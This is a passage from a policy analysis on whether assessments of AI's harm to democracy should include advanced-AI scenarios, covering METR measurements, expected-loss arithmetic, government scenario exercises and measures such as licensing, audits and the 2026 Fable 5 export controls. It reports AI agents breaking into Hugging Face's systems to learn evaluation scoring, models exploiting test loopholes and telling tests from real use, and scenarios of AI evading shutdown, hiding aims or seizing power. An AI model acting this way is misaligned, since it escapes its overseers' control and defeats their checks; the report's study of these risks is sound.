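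Those are mostly software tasks with answers a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the trend misleads people about ordinary work. It cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

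Both measurements could be right, since a well-defined task with a clear answer is easier than the same work inside a company. Neither measures political work. Commanding an army or running a ministry is largely a matter of the judgment METR found weaker, so a longer time horizon is only indirect evidence for scenarios in which AI replaces soldiers and officials.

There is more direct evidence for the secret takeover scenario's premise that a company's best AI improves faster than outsiders realize. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data, which included three internal models better than any available to the public. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that in October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with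 the research.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from rival developers. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Election researchers face a similar difficulty with social media companies. In both cases, the organizations best placed to document a harm are private companies that may have reasons to withhold the evidence.

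The July incident is the clearest observed case of AI acting outside the limits people set. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". But people regained control, and the target was a technology company rather than a court, parliament or election office.

Anthropic claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR assessed this claim in its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's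 methods would detect a higher risk.

METR concluded that the risk from uncontrolled AI was low, which someone could cite as a reason to leave it out of an assessment. But that conclusion rests on AI's limited ability, so it has to be checked again whenever ability grows, and the time horizon is doubling several times a year. Good safeguards would have been a more durable basis for it.

### Opposite errors in the forecasts

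Forecasters have usually underestimated AI's abilities, whereas forecasters of electoral harm have tended to overestimate it. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, were furthest off. AI experts were closer but still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most, but he had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of the year, and it reached 94% in September.

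These scores concern mathematics, revenue and similar measures, so they don't justify raising every estimate of danger. They do weaken one argument for a narrow scope, which is that people who expect rapid progress have usually exaggerated. The clearest exaggerations were predictions about how fakes would affect the 2024 elections.

Persuasion is one of the few subjects covered by both records. Sam Altman predicted in October 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". Hackenburg and colleagues' results largely support the first part of his prediction for text conversations, but the strange outcomes haven't been visible in elections. If AI is a normal technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, such a delay between an ability and its effects is to be expected, though it could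 end once campaigns learn how to hold people's attention.

### Claims about the past and claims about the future

Some claims about the past are guesses, such as the claim that deepfakes swung an election, while predictions about next year can be much better supported. METR's measurements, for example, give good reason to expect that AI will complete longer software tasks in 2027 than in 2026. A scope rule that excludes future harms would therefore keep some guesses and discard some well-founded predictions.

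Evidence of what AI can do also needs the same treatment on both sides. It would be inconsistent to dismiss the July break-in at Hugging Face because no democratic institution suffered, and then cite chatbots that beat champion debaters as proof of harm to elections. Both are observations of what AI can do under particular conditions. The break-in even goes further than the persuasion experiments, since it damaged a real organization, while the participants who changed their minds about a British policy had volunteered for a study.

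The evidence is still stronger for present harms that have reached voters. New Hampshire residents received the fake Biden call, and campaigns spent millions of dollars broadcasting invented scenes of their opponents. No one has observed a ruler using AI to govern without depending on citizens, or an AI that a government tried and failed to switch off. Researchers have observed some of the abilities those events would require, but in companies whose records are only partly public.

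## How to assess a scenario whose probability is unknown

A team can use recent elections to estimate how often campaigns will broadcast invented scenes of their opponents, but it has no past cases from which to estimate the chance of a ruler governing without depending on citizens. Ranking harms by probability times severity doesn't work when one of the probabilities could be almost anything.

### An illustrative calculation

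The figures in this example are hypothetical. Harm A, perhaps a steady supply of deceptive campaign material, has a probability of 0.8 and a severity of 2, so its expected loss is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Scenario B, perhaps a seizure of power using obedient machines, has a severity of 1,000, and informed people estimate its probability at between 0.0001 and 0.05, so its expected loss is between 0.1 and 50.

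A and B rank equally when B's probability is 1.6 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0016. That is well inside the range, so two careful teams could rank them in opposite orders without either making a mistake.

Taking the middle of the range doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends on how the middle is calculated. The arithmetic mean of 0.0001 and 0.05 is about 0.025, which gives B an expected loss of 25. But because the top figure is 500 times the bottom one, a team could just as reasonably use the geometric mean (the square root of their product). That is about 0.0022, which gives B an expected loss of 2.2, barely above A's.

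The ranking also leaves out what a government can do about each danger. Suppose two policies cost the same, and one reduces A by 20% while the other reduces B by 1%. The policy on A prevents a loss of 0.32 whatever B's probability is.

| Probability of B | Expected loss from B (A: 1.6) | Loss that the policy on B prevents (policy on A: 0.32) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.0016 | 1.6 | 0.016 |
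| 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.032 | 32 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 0.5 |

The policy on B is now better only if B's probability is above 0.032, 20 times the earlier threshold. At a probability of 0.01, B is six times as large a danger as A, but money spent on A prevents three times as much loss as money spent on B. The tractability of a harm, meaning how much of it a policy can remove, therefore matters as much as its size.

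Tractability is also uncertain, because nobody has measured how much any law reduces the chance of an AI-assisted coup. If the policy removed 5% of B, the threshold would fall to 0.0064. The severity of 1,000 is also a judgment about how bad it would be to lose self-government, perhaps irreversibly, and voters have at least as good a claim to make it as analysts do.

### How much probability a scenario needs

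In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms already treat many people as possible heart attack patients who turn out not to be, because missing a real case is much worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts instead risk missing real cases, because they consider convicting an innocent person worse than freeing a guilty one. In both settings, the burden of proof depends on which mistake would be worse.

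Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster seals had warned the day before that cold weather could make them fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers told the official inquiry that they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the inquiry, asked NASA engineers for their own estimates, which were about 1 in 100. The two figures differ by a factor of 1,000, twice the spread in the example above, so wide disagreement over probability isn't unique to AI. Price thinks that because doing nothing is also a choice, risk managers have to work with rough, contested figures.

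He admits that it was unusually clear who the experts were in the *Challenger* case, since the engineers had designed the part they were worried about. For AI and democracy, the relevant expertise is divided. A computer scientist may know whether a model would carry out an illegal order, but has no special knowledge of whether generals would let it replace their soldiers. Price relies mostly on the concern of leading AI scientists, whose expertise covers only the first question.

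A low bar for including scenarios seems to admit any disaster that someone can imagine, as does Bengio's case for caution. Philosophers call this objection "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and threatens a catastrophe so vast that even a minute chance of it seems to justify paying. Someone could claim, for example, that AI will soon make an image that hypnotizes an entire electorate. Nobody can prove this impossible, and the harm would be enormous. Price replies that people should lean on the expertise of whoever raises the concern, and that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. His reply makes a scenario's place in a report depend on its supporters' reputations, so a report would leave out a danger just because no prominent scientist had taken it up.

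Assessors could rely less on reputation by asking how the disaster is supposed to happen. People who put forward the scenario should be able to set out the steps, show that people have observed at least one of them or are openly working toward it, and name something measurable whose absence would count against the scenario. The hypnotic image fails this test because nobody can describe how it would work. Without evidence, it is also just as easy to imagine that studying such images would teach a dictator to make one, which cancels out the fear that a dictator will use one.

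The scenario in which a company executive uses an unreleased model to gain power passes this test. The steps are clear, and METR found that Anthropic had internal models better than any available to the public. Outside evaluators could also track that gap, and the scenario would be weaker if the gap closed. The super AI scenario in the Parliamentary Assembly's resolution would pass only if the AI did not have to be conscious, because nobody knows how to measure consciousness in a machine.

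The test would also exclude a real danger if nobody had yet worked out its steps. A scenario that passes can be included in the report, but passing doesn't justify a law or a large budget, because the test doesn't estimate the scenario's probability.

### Acting before the evidence arrives

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, describes an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long, and warns that a sudden leap in AI's abilities could make later measures impossible. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes the passage as part of its foundations.

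Because of this dilemma, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* focuses on the frontier, where scientific understanding is thinnest. It drops bias, privacy and copyright, which the previous edition covered. NIST's scope rule excludes risks with thin evidence, but the report treats thin evidence as a reason to include them. According to the report, models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A government that waits for test results may therefore wait for evidence that never comes.

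Others would rather wait before taking steps that are hard to undo. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani and 16 colleagues argue that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" if governments want to pursue "highly committal" policy. A strict law has drawbacks even if the danger turns out not to be real. The paper calls for research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what existing tools can already do. For a faked campaign video, that would be the extra harm compared with one edited by hand. The paper also calls for a blueprint that matches policies to different conditions in society, which would let a government plan for a scenario without acting on it yet.

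Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI Snake Oil* (2024), calling estimates of the probability of AGI risk meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate them. If they are right, the range for scenario B in the example has no basis. But their argument applies to the low end of the range as much as the high end. A team that refuses to estimate a probability hasn't shown that it is zero, and still has to decide whether to include the scenario.

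Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Harms that are hard to measure get less study, and unprecedented ones leave no record until they happen, as with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries also called for more research as a way to delay regulation.

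They add that five of the 17 people who wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* had company ties that the article didn't list. These ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

A high standard of evidence would delay action on present harms too. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford policy center, who dismissed action on AI discrimination because there hadn't been "massive evidence" of it. The same reasoning could postpone rules on election deepfakes indefinitely, since nobody has shown that a deepfake changed an election result. People who want assessments to cover only documented harms should therefore be careful not to require too much documentation.

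Casper and colleagues propose separating rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind of rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is the second. They accept that limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but think it is a reason to require disclosure sooner. They disagree with Bommasani and colleagues less than it seems, because that group applies its high standard only to highly committal policy and also calls for incident reporting and a registry.

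Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence, such as registering powerful models, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States had fully adopted one, a national AI institute.

Nearly all the duties on the list fall on developers, and none requires a government to document its own use of AI, which leaves a gap for democratic harm. Whistleblower protection might expose the executive with the secret model. But if a head of state were replacing officials with obedient AI, these measures would reveal it to the public only if the developer's reports on customer use happened to mention it. Requiring ministries to publish which decisions they have handed to AI would fill much of the gap.

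### Scenario exercises without probabilities

Several governments and research organizations have tried to plan for advanced AI without estimating how likely it is. On March 26, 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, ran a workshop in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. The roughly 30 participants included security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes how the organizers combined five possible paths of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers to produce 30 scenarios. They chose five, favoring extreme ones because governments had neglected them.

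Cass-Beggs and da Mota still use a probability in their justification, writing that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for governments to have no plan. In the example above, 5% is the top of B's range, where B ranks first with or without a policy to compare. At 0.1%, B would rank second in both cases.

The workshop was about national security, but one of its scenarios, "Hyperpower", raises a constitutional problem. In it, one company or country controls a superintelligence, which creates a danger of global tyranny. The recommendations include checks and balances to stop a chief executive and allies, a political or military leader, or a single country from taking control.

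The exercise is less useful for understanding how democracies would get to that point. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider human control of superintelligence highly unlikely, and included that scenario because some companies and officials hope for it. They left out a separate scenario for AI at roughly human level because they expected this stage to be brief. But AI could first replace soldiers and officials during this stage, while courts and voters still had some power to object. If it lasted ten years instead of one, it would be the most important period for protecting a democracy.

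Britain's Government Office for Science developed the scenarios in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* in 2023, published them in April 2025, and replaced them 14 months later because AI had changed so much. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the replacement, scores each of its five scenarios from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes, whether people can control it and how many jobs it replaces. Estimating the scenarios' likelihood was outside the project's scope.

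The democratic harms in these scenarios don't follow a scale from present to speculative. In "Slow Burn", the mildest scenario, hostile states use AI agents to hold persuasive conversations with voters before elections, which erodes trust in democratic processes. In "Open Frontier", where AI progress also slows, operators sometimes lose control of AI systems that then gather resources and avoid shutdown. In "Transformation Economy", AI mostly does what people intend, but they override its decisions less and less often. Only "Take-Off" has AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything. A team that left out AGI because progress might slow would still have to consider loss of control.

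GO-Science acknowledges that its six uncertainties don't explicitly focus on effects on society, and it mentions elections only in passing. Its scenarios also assume that the British government doesn't intervene, so that departments can test their own policies against them. This makes sense for planning, but it leaves out any future in which the British government is the danger. Departments that use the scenarios to work out how they would meet their objectives are also unlikely to consider whether someone should stop them.

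Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, describe eight scenarios for RAND, an American research organization. They assumed that AGI was possible, looked for unlikely outcomes with extreme effects, and tested them in 26 interviews with experts on AI and geopolitics. In four scenarios several actors develop AGI, and in the other four one actor leads. Each group contains one outcome that strengthens the United States, one that strengthens its adversaries, one that weakens both, and one in which development stops.

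"Authoritarian Advantage" is the scenario most relevant to democracy. Dictators' subordinates have long told them what they want to hear. In this scenario, AGI gives dictators an adviser with no reason to flatter them and makes surveillance far more thorough, while privacy laws, civil liberties and public consultation slow its adoption in democracies. This assumes that a dictator's AI would be truthful, but it might not be if the dictator punished unwelcome answers during its training.

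In "The AGI Coup", AI systems cooperate to take power from every government. Pavel and colleagues don't try to explain how this would happen, so the scenario as written would do badly if judged on whether it lays out the steps involved.

The larger problem for an assessment of democratic harm is that Pavel and colleagues judge success in the RAND scenarios by national power. In "The New '90s", the US government takes direct control of AGI development and decides who gets access, and they count this as a gain for the United States. They assume the country finds suitable ways to govern the technology and don't examine what a president could do with it at home, although this is the scenario that puts the most capable AI in the hands of one government.

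Exercises can also reveal how officials might behave. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a decisive advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal processes. A real cabinet might be more careful than the participants, but the finding suggests that officials' belief that AGI was close could harm democratic procedure even if they were wrong.

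### Two registers, with triggers between them

A team that ranks an AI-assisted coup alongside deepfakes has to invent a probability for the coup, but if it leaves the coup out, nobody has to watch for it. The team could instead keep two risk registers, which are lists of dangers with someone responsible for each, and use one of them for scenarios whose probability is unknown.

The documented register would hold observed harms, which the team could rank by expected loss and by how much of that loss a policy could remove. The scenario register would hold unranked entries. Each would list the scenario's steps, the step with the weakest evidence, a warning sign, a review date, and forecasts for the team to score later.

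Some subjects would appear in both registers. For power concentration, the documented register would list AI companies' existing influence over governments, which competition authorities and lobbying regulators can already address. The scenario register would list the possibility of a ruler who no longer needs soldiers. That entry would show that the legislature needs to act, because only a legislature could decide in advance how much of an army may operate without people.

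The weakness of keeping two registers is that money tends to follow rankings. Officials could put every awkward scenario in the unranked register and never read it again, and the method doesn't determine how much to spend on each register. In a footnote about regulating advanced AI, Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that experts estimate the benefits and risks, while the political process, ideally with citizens taking part, decides how much risk is acceptable. A parliament could similarly set aside a fixed share of its AI budget for the unranked register and debate that share openly.

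Triggers would move entries from one register to the other. The 2025 edition of the Safety Report describes companies and governments developing early warning systems. Some of these set off specific safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears, while others put the burden of proof on developers, who must show that a model is safe before releasing it. The RAND team similarly looked for "signposts", events that would show whether a scenario's assumptions were holding.

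Triggers have to refer to something observable. The arrival of AGI wouldn't work, because experts disagree about what counts as AGI, and Mitre and Predd call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable" in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. Better triggers for democratic harm would be a ministry whose officials almost never overturn its AI's decisions, or an army that buys weapons that can fire without human approval. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would have moved "AI agents act outside their limits" to the documented register, but "AI that nobody can stop" would have remained in the scenario register because people regained control.

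An entry should also lose priority or leave the register if its warning sign hasn't appeared by the review date. This partly answers Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' complaint that claims about AGI can't be refuted.

A trigger can fail because the sign appears too late, because a company keeps it secret, or because the officials responsible for announcing it are reluctant to do so. In an election year, a government might not want to announce that its own ministries had met the condition, so it would be better to give that job to an independent auditor or a parliamentary committee. Even an obvious sign may not produce action. In RAND's scenario "The Corked Bottle", the United States and China both sign a treaty restricting AGI after an AI accident, then secretly evade it.

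### Measures that help in every scenario

A team can avoid some of these difficulties by looking for measures that would be useful whichever scenario comes true. GO-Science recommends testing a policy against all five of its scenarios and giving priority to actions that help in more than one.

In the example above, the policy that removed 1% of B was the better choice only if B's probability exceeded 0.032. A measure that removed 15% of A as well as 1% of B would be better than the policy on A once that probability exceeded 0.008. The team would still not know B's probability, but its decision would depend less on it.

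One candidate rule for democratic institutions would require a named official to be able to explain and reverse any decision that AI helps to make. In GO-Science's "Slow Burn" scenario, this would let a citizen challenge a mistaken benefits decision. In "Transformation Economy", it would slow the loss of human influence over government. In "Take-Off", it would do very little, because people approve recommendations they can barely understand and the AI is hiding its aims.

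Measures that help in every scenario may be weakest against the worst outcomes, and a team that recommended only those measures would be assuming that the worst outcomes won't happen. The team can also check measures only against the scenarios it wrote down. GO-Science's five scenarios include no British government that abuses AI, so a rule that depends on honest ministers could work in all five and still fail under an abusive government, when it would be needed most.

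## Whether measures against advanced-AI risks protect or weaken democracy

Some measures against advanced AI would give new powers to the governments and companies that a democracy needs to restrain. This affects whether assessments of democratic harm should include advanced-AI scenarios. Including them may add to that harm if planning for AGI mostly produces secrecy, licensing and emergency powers, but it also helps with present harms if the planning mostly produces transparency and checks on power.

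Fear of powerful technology has led to some proposals that would protect democracy and others that would weaken it. In a post for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, Bullock draws on his work with Hammond and Krier on AGI and the state to recommend that governments adopt privacy-protecting technology, make automated decisions auditable, and require an official to approve the most serious ones. According to *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was considering inventions that might destroy civilization, proposed that citizens be required to wear "freedom tags" so that cameras and microphones could follow them continuously.

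The effect of including a scenario therefore depends on the measures a team attaches to it. The table compares nine measures in their usual form, though the details of a law could change any entry.

| Measure | Present harm it reduces | Scenario it addresses | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Very little, since crude tools can make election fakes | Uncontrolled AI; a company's secret model, if the license covers training | The licensing agency and established companies |
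| Limits on open-weight models | Abuse of models whose safeguards users have removed | Dangerous copies that nobody can recall | Companies that keep their models private |
| Secret safety research | None directly | Uncontrolled AI that could study published defenses | Laboratories and security agencies |
| Executive pre-release access | Cyberattacks on public services | Models with dangerous hacking abilities | The executive and its chosen partners |
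| Outside audits | Political bias, if auditors test for it | Uncontrolled AI and hidden loyalties | Auditors and whoever hires them |
| Incident reporting | Fraud and impersonation, if the law covers them | Early losses of control | The agency that receives the reports, and the public if it publishes them |
| Whistleblower protection | Hidden safety failures and illegal surveillance | A secret seizure of power | Employees, courts and the press |
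| Antitrust | A few companies' influence over public debate | Corporate power concentration | Competition authorities and smaller rivals |
| Public participation | Rules that ignore the people they affect | The decision to build AGI or delegate government to it | Citizens and whoever sets their agenda |

### Licenses, open weights and secret laboratories

Licensing would require developers to get permission before training or releasing very capable models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how this could work. The most capable systems take months to train and use much of a company's computing power, so a government could identify the largest projects and authorize only developers who accept oversight. It could also limit access to the newest chips, which are scarce, to developers who take part.

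Whether licensing would stop the executive with the secret model depends on what the license covers. Requiring a license to release models would not affect a model the company never releases, but requiring one to train them would alert the regulator before the model existed. Neither requirement helps if the danger comes from the government that issues the licenses.

Some licensing proposals would also weaken ordinary legal safeguards. One would exempt the regulator from administrative procedure statutes so that it can keep pace with the technology. Another would classify AI research, as the United States classifies sensitive nuclear research, which could stop scientists from publishing their work.

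Limits on open-weight models raise a similar difficulty. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned, and anyone who has them can run the model. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. But public weights let researchers examine a model without its owner's consent, and make it harder for one company to threaten to cut off customers. Limits on publishing weights also raise a free-speech question. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

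Bengio, who wants strong rules against uncontrolled AI, concedes that licensing and limits on open release could damage democracy. If only a few laboratories may work on the most dangerous systems, he writes, whoever controls them "may wield dangerously excessive power". He proposes that a network of laboratories in several democracies develop AI to defend people against rogue AI. The laboratories would be nonprofits, mostly publicly funded but independent of any government, and their rules would forbid using the technology for military or economic dominance. If one country's democracy collapsed, or one laboratory lost control of its AI, the other laboratories would have comparable systems.

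The laboratories would share their results with each other but keep many of them from everyone else, because a rogue AI with internet access could read published defenses and design attacks around them. This secrecy is the proposal's greatest weakness for democracy. Having several laboratories protects against domination by one country or company, but voters would still know little about organizations trying to build the world's most capable AI and working closely with security agencies. A laboratory could keep its defensive methods confidential and still publish its budget, its accidents and a list of the agencies with access to its models.

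A nonprofit AI lab may not stay one. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later raised billions from investors to pay for its research. Bengio proposes public funding to reduce the pressure to seek investors, but he acknowledges that governments may attach conditions and might even want to use the AI against domestic political opponents. He hopes democracies can prevent this by negotiating the funding together.

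### Executive access in the United States

Bengio also warned of what might happen if a single democracy controlled the most advanced AI and then had a political crisis. In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly one country can take such systems away from everyone else.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order President Trump signed on June 2, directed agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the company and the government would choose together. The order includes an explicit statement that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

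The government's reasons were mainly about security. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, and early access would give officials time to fix weaknesses before attackers found them. The order also aims to get defensive tools to rural hospitals, community banks, and state and local authorities. The last of these run American elections, so this could reduce a present danger to democracy.

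On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking. Three days later the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. The company couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

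The Trump administration and Anthropic gave different accounts of the export controls on Anthropic's models. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, feared the models could reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. A White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes another official, who blamed the company's handling of the problem. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that other available models could do the same things. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

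Reporters who saw Lutnick's letter differed on whether it justified the decision. Reuters reported that the letter expressed fear of foreign military use, while *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, said it referred to the relevant laws but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

The legal basis was also doubtful. The letter cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies that, according to one expert, the department had never used in this way. Export rules deal with transfers across borders, but Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that these models stay in the United States and customers elsewhere use them over the internet. Hoefer (2026) adds in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that a series of such decisions can come to act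 like a rule, even though the people affected never had a chance to comment.

Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the department ended the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day after a nineteen-day absence. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited until July for approval to release it more widely.

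Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. The center leans left, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion. Adam Conner, who wrote the center's article, repeated the charge that October in the legal publication Lawfare. By then the government had reportedly completed its voluntary framework but had not published it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether developers could share them with other governments.

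"Licensing" fairly describes what happened in June and July, when one company needed a license and another waited for permission. It is harder to say whether the term still fits, because the framework is secret. That secrecy is the main danger to democracy. Conner imagines an administration naming its own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and excluding the other party's. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the excluded party would have no way to find out. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government able to hold up a company's revenue can demand concessions, including over its models' output.

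The dispute with Anthropic makes this worry more than theoretical. Earlier in 2026 the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government put it on a national security blacklist. A ruler who no longer wanted to depend on citizens would need such surveillance and weapons. There is no proof that the June order was a reprisal, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved Fable 5 before its release. Conner grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But a government with this much discretion could use it to punish the next company that refuses.

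Companies may also gain from the arrangement. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order has agencies design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. Leading firms could help write rules that make them trusted partners and leave smaller rivals waiting for access.

The Atlantic Council article proposes checks that would keep early access but limit the government's discretion. The Commerce Department would publish its criteria for restricting a model, and could act only on a written finding by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. Conner would add court review and a possible congressional override. The expiry rule wouldn't have shortened the June shutdown,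 which lasted nineteen days, but the reporting rule would have required the government to justify it to Congress within the first two days.

Leaving AGI out of an assessment would not have prevented any of this, because officials were reacting to hacking skills that models already had. A team that had studied power concentration would at least have had a reason to ask who oversees the NSA's decisions.

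### Audits, incident reports and whistleblowers

On September 29 Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies later agreed at a meeting with officials to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027.

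Outside audits spread knowledge beyond the company without letting officials decide what the company may release, so they carry less risk of abuse than licensing. Their value depends largely on who chooses the auditor. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets up no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company can therefore hire an evaluator it is comfortable with. Even an independent evaluator may be unable to tell the public what it saw, as METR found when Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence.

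*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rated the companies' earlier voluntary safety policies and commitments to governments as "failing" on legitimacy, because nobody had authorized them democratically and the companies did not have to justify their decisions in any forum. It also rated them "failing" on the public's power to contest those decisions. The later accord adds auditors but gives the public no new way to object.

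The accord's controls concentrate on hacking and on biological and chemical threats, and do not cover elections. An auditor with access to a model could also test whether it treats political parties evenly, which would help with a present harm, and whether it secretly favors its developer, which would help with a possible coup. The same staff could run both tests with the same access.

Incident reporting also addresses both kinds of harm if the law defines "incident" broadly enough. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems without permission during testing, and OpenAI and Meta have also reported incidents. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organization, considers such voluntary reports insufficient. Arnold wants mandatory reporting, powers to investigate, and more visibility into how companies use AI internally, which would bear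 directly on the secret-model scenario. A legislature could extend the same system to mass impersonation of candidates. It should also require publication where possible, since reports that go only to the executive would give officials more information that the public lacks.

Whistleblower protection gives officials the least new power of the nine measures. It lets an engineer report a hidden model or a civil servant report illegal surveillance, and it does little harm if neither danger is real. It covers a coup from inside government only if it protects public employees and lets them go to a court or parliamentary committee instead of their own minister. It also requires employees who know what is happening. An organization that replaces most of its staff with obedient AI will have few people left to report it, so this protection would weaken as the power-concentration scenario advanced.

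### Antitrust and public participation

Antitrust law could limit both the influence that AI companies have now and the corporate dominance that Allen and Weyl fear. It would do nothing to stop a head of state from misusing AI. A government could also threaten to break up companies that displease it, though independent courts reduce that danger.

Competition may also lead developers to give safety a lower priority, which is one reason Bengio wants his laboratories to be nonprofits. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly and develop common standards. These meetings could spread good practice, but they could also let six large companies settle on rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. Competition authorities could allow the meetings on condition that the companies publish the results and admit smaller developers.

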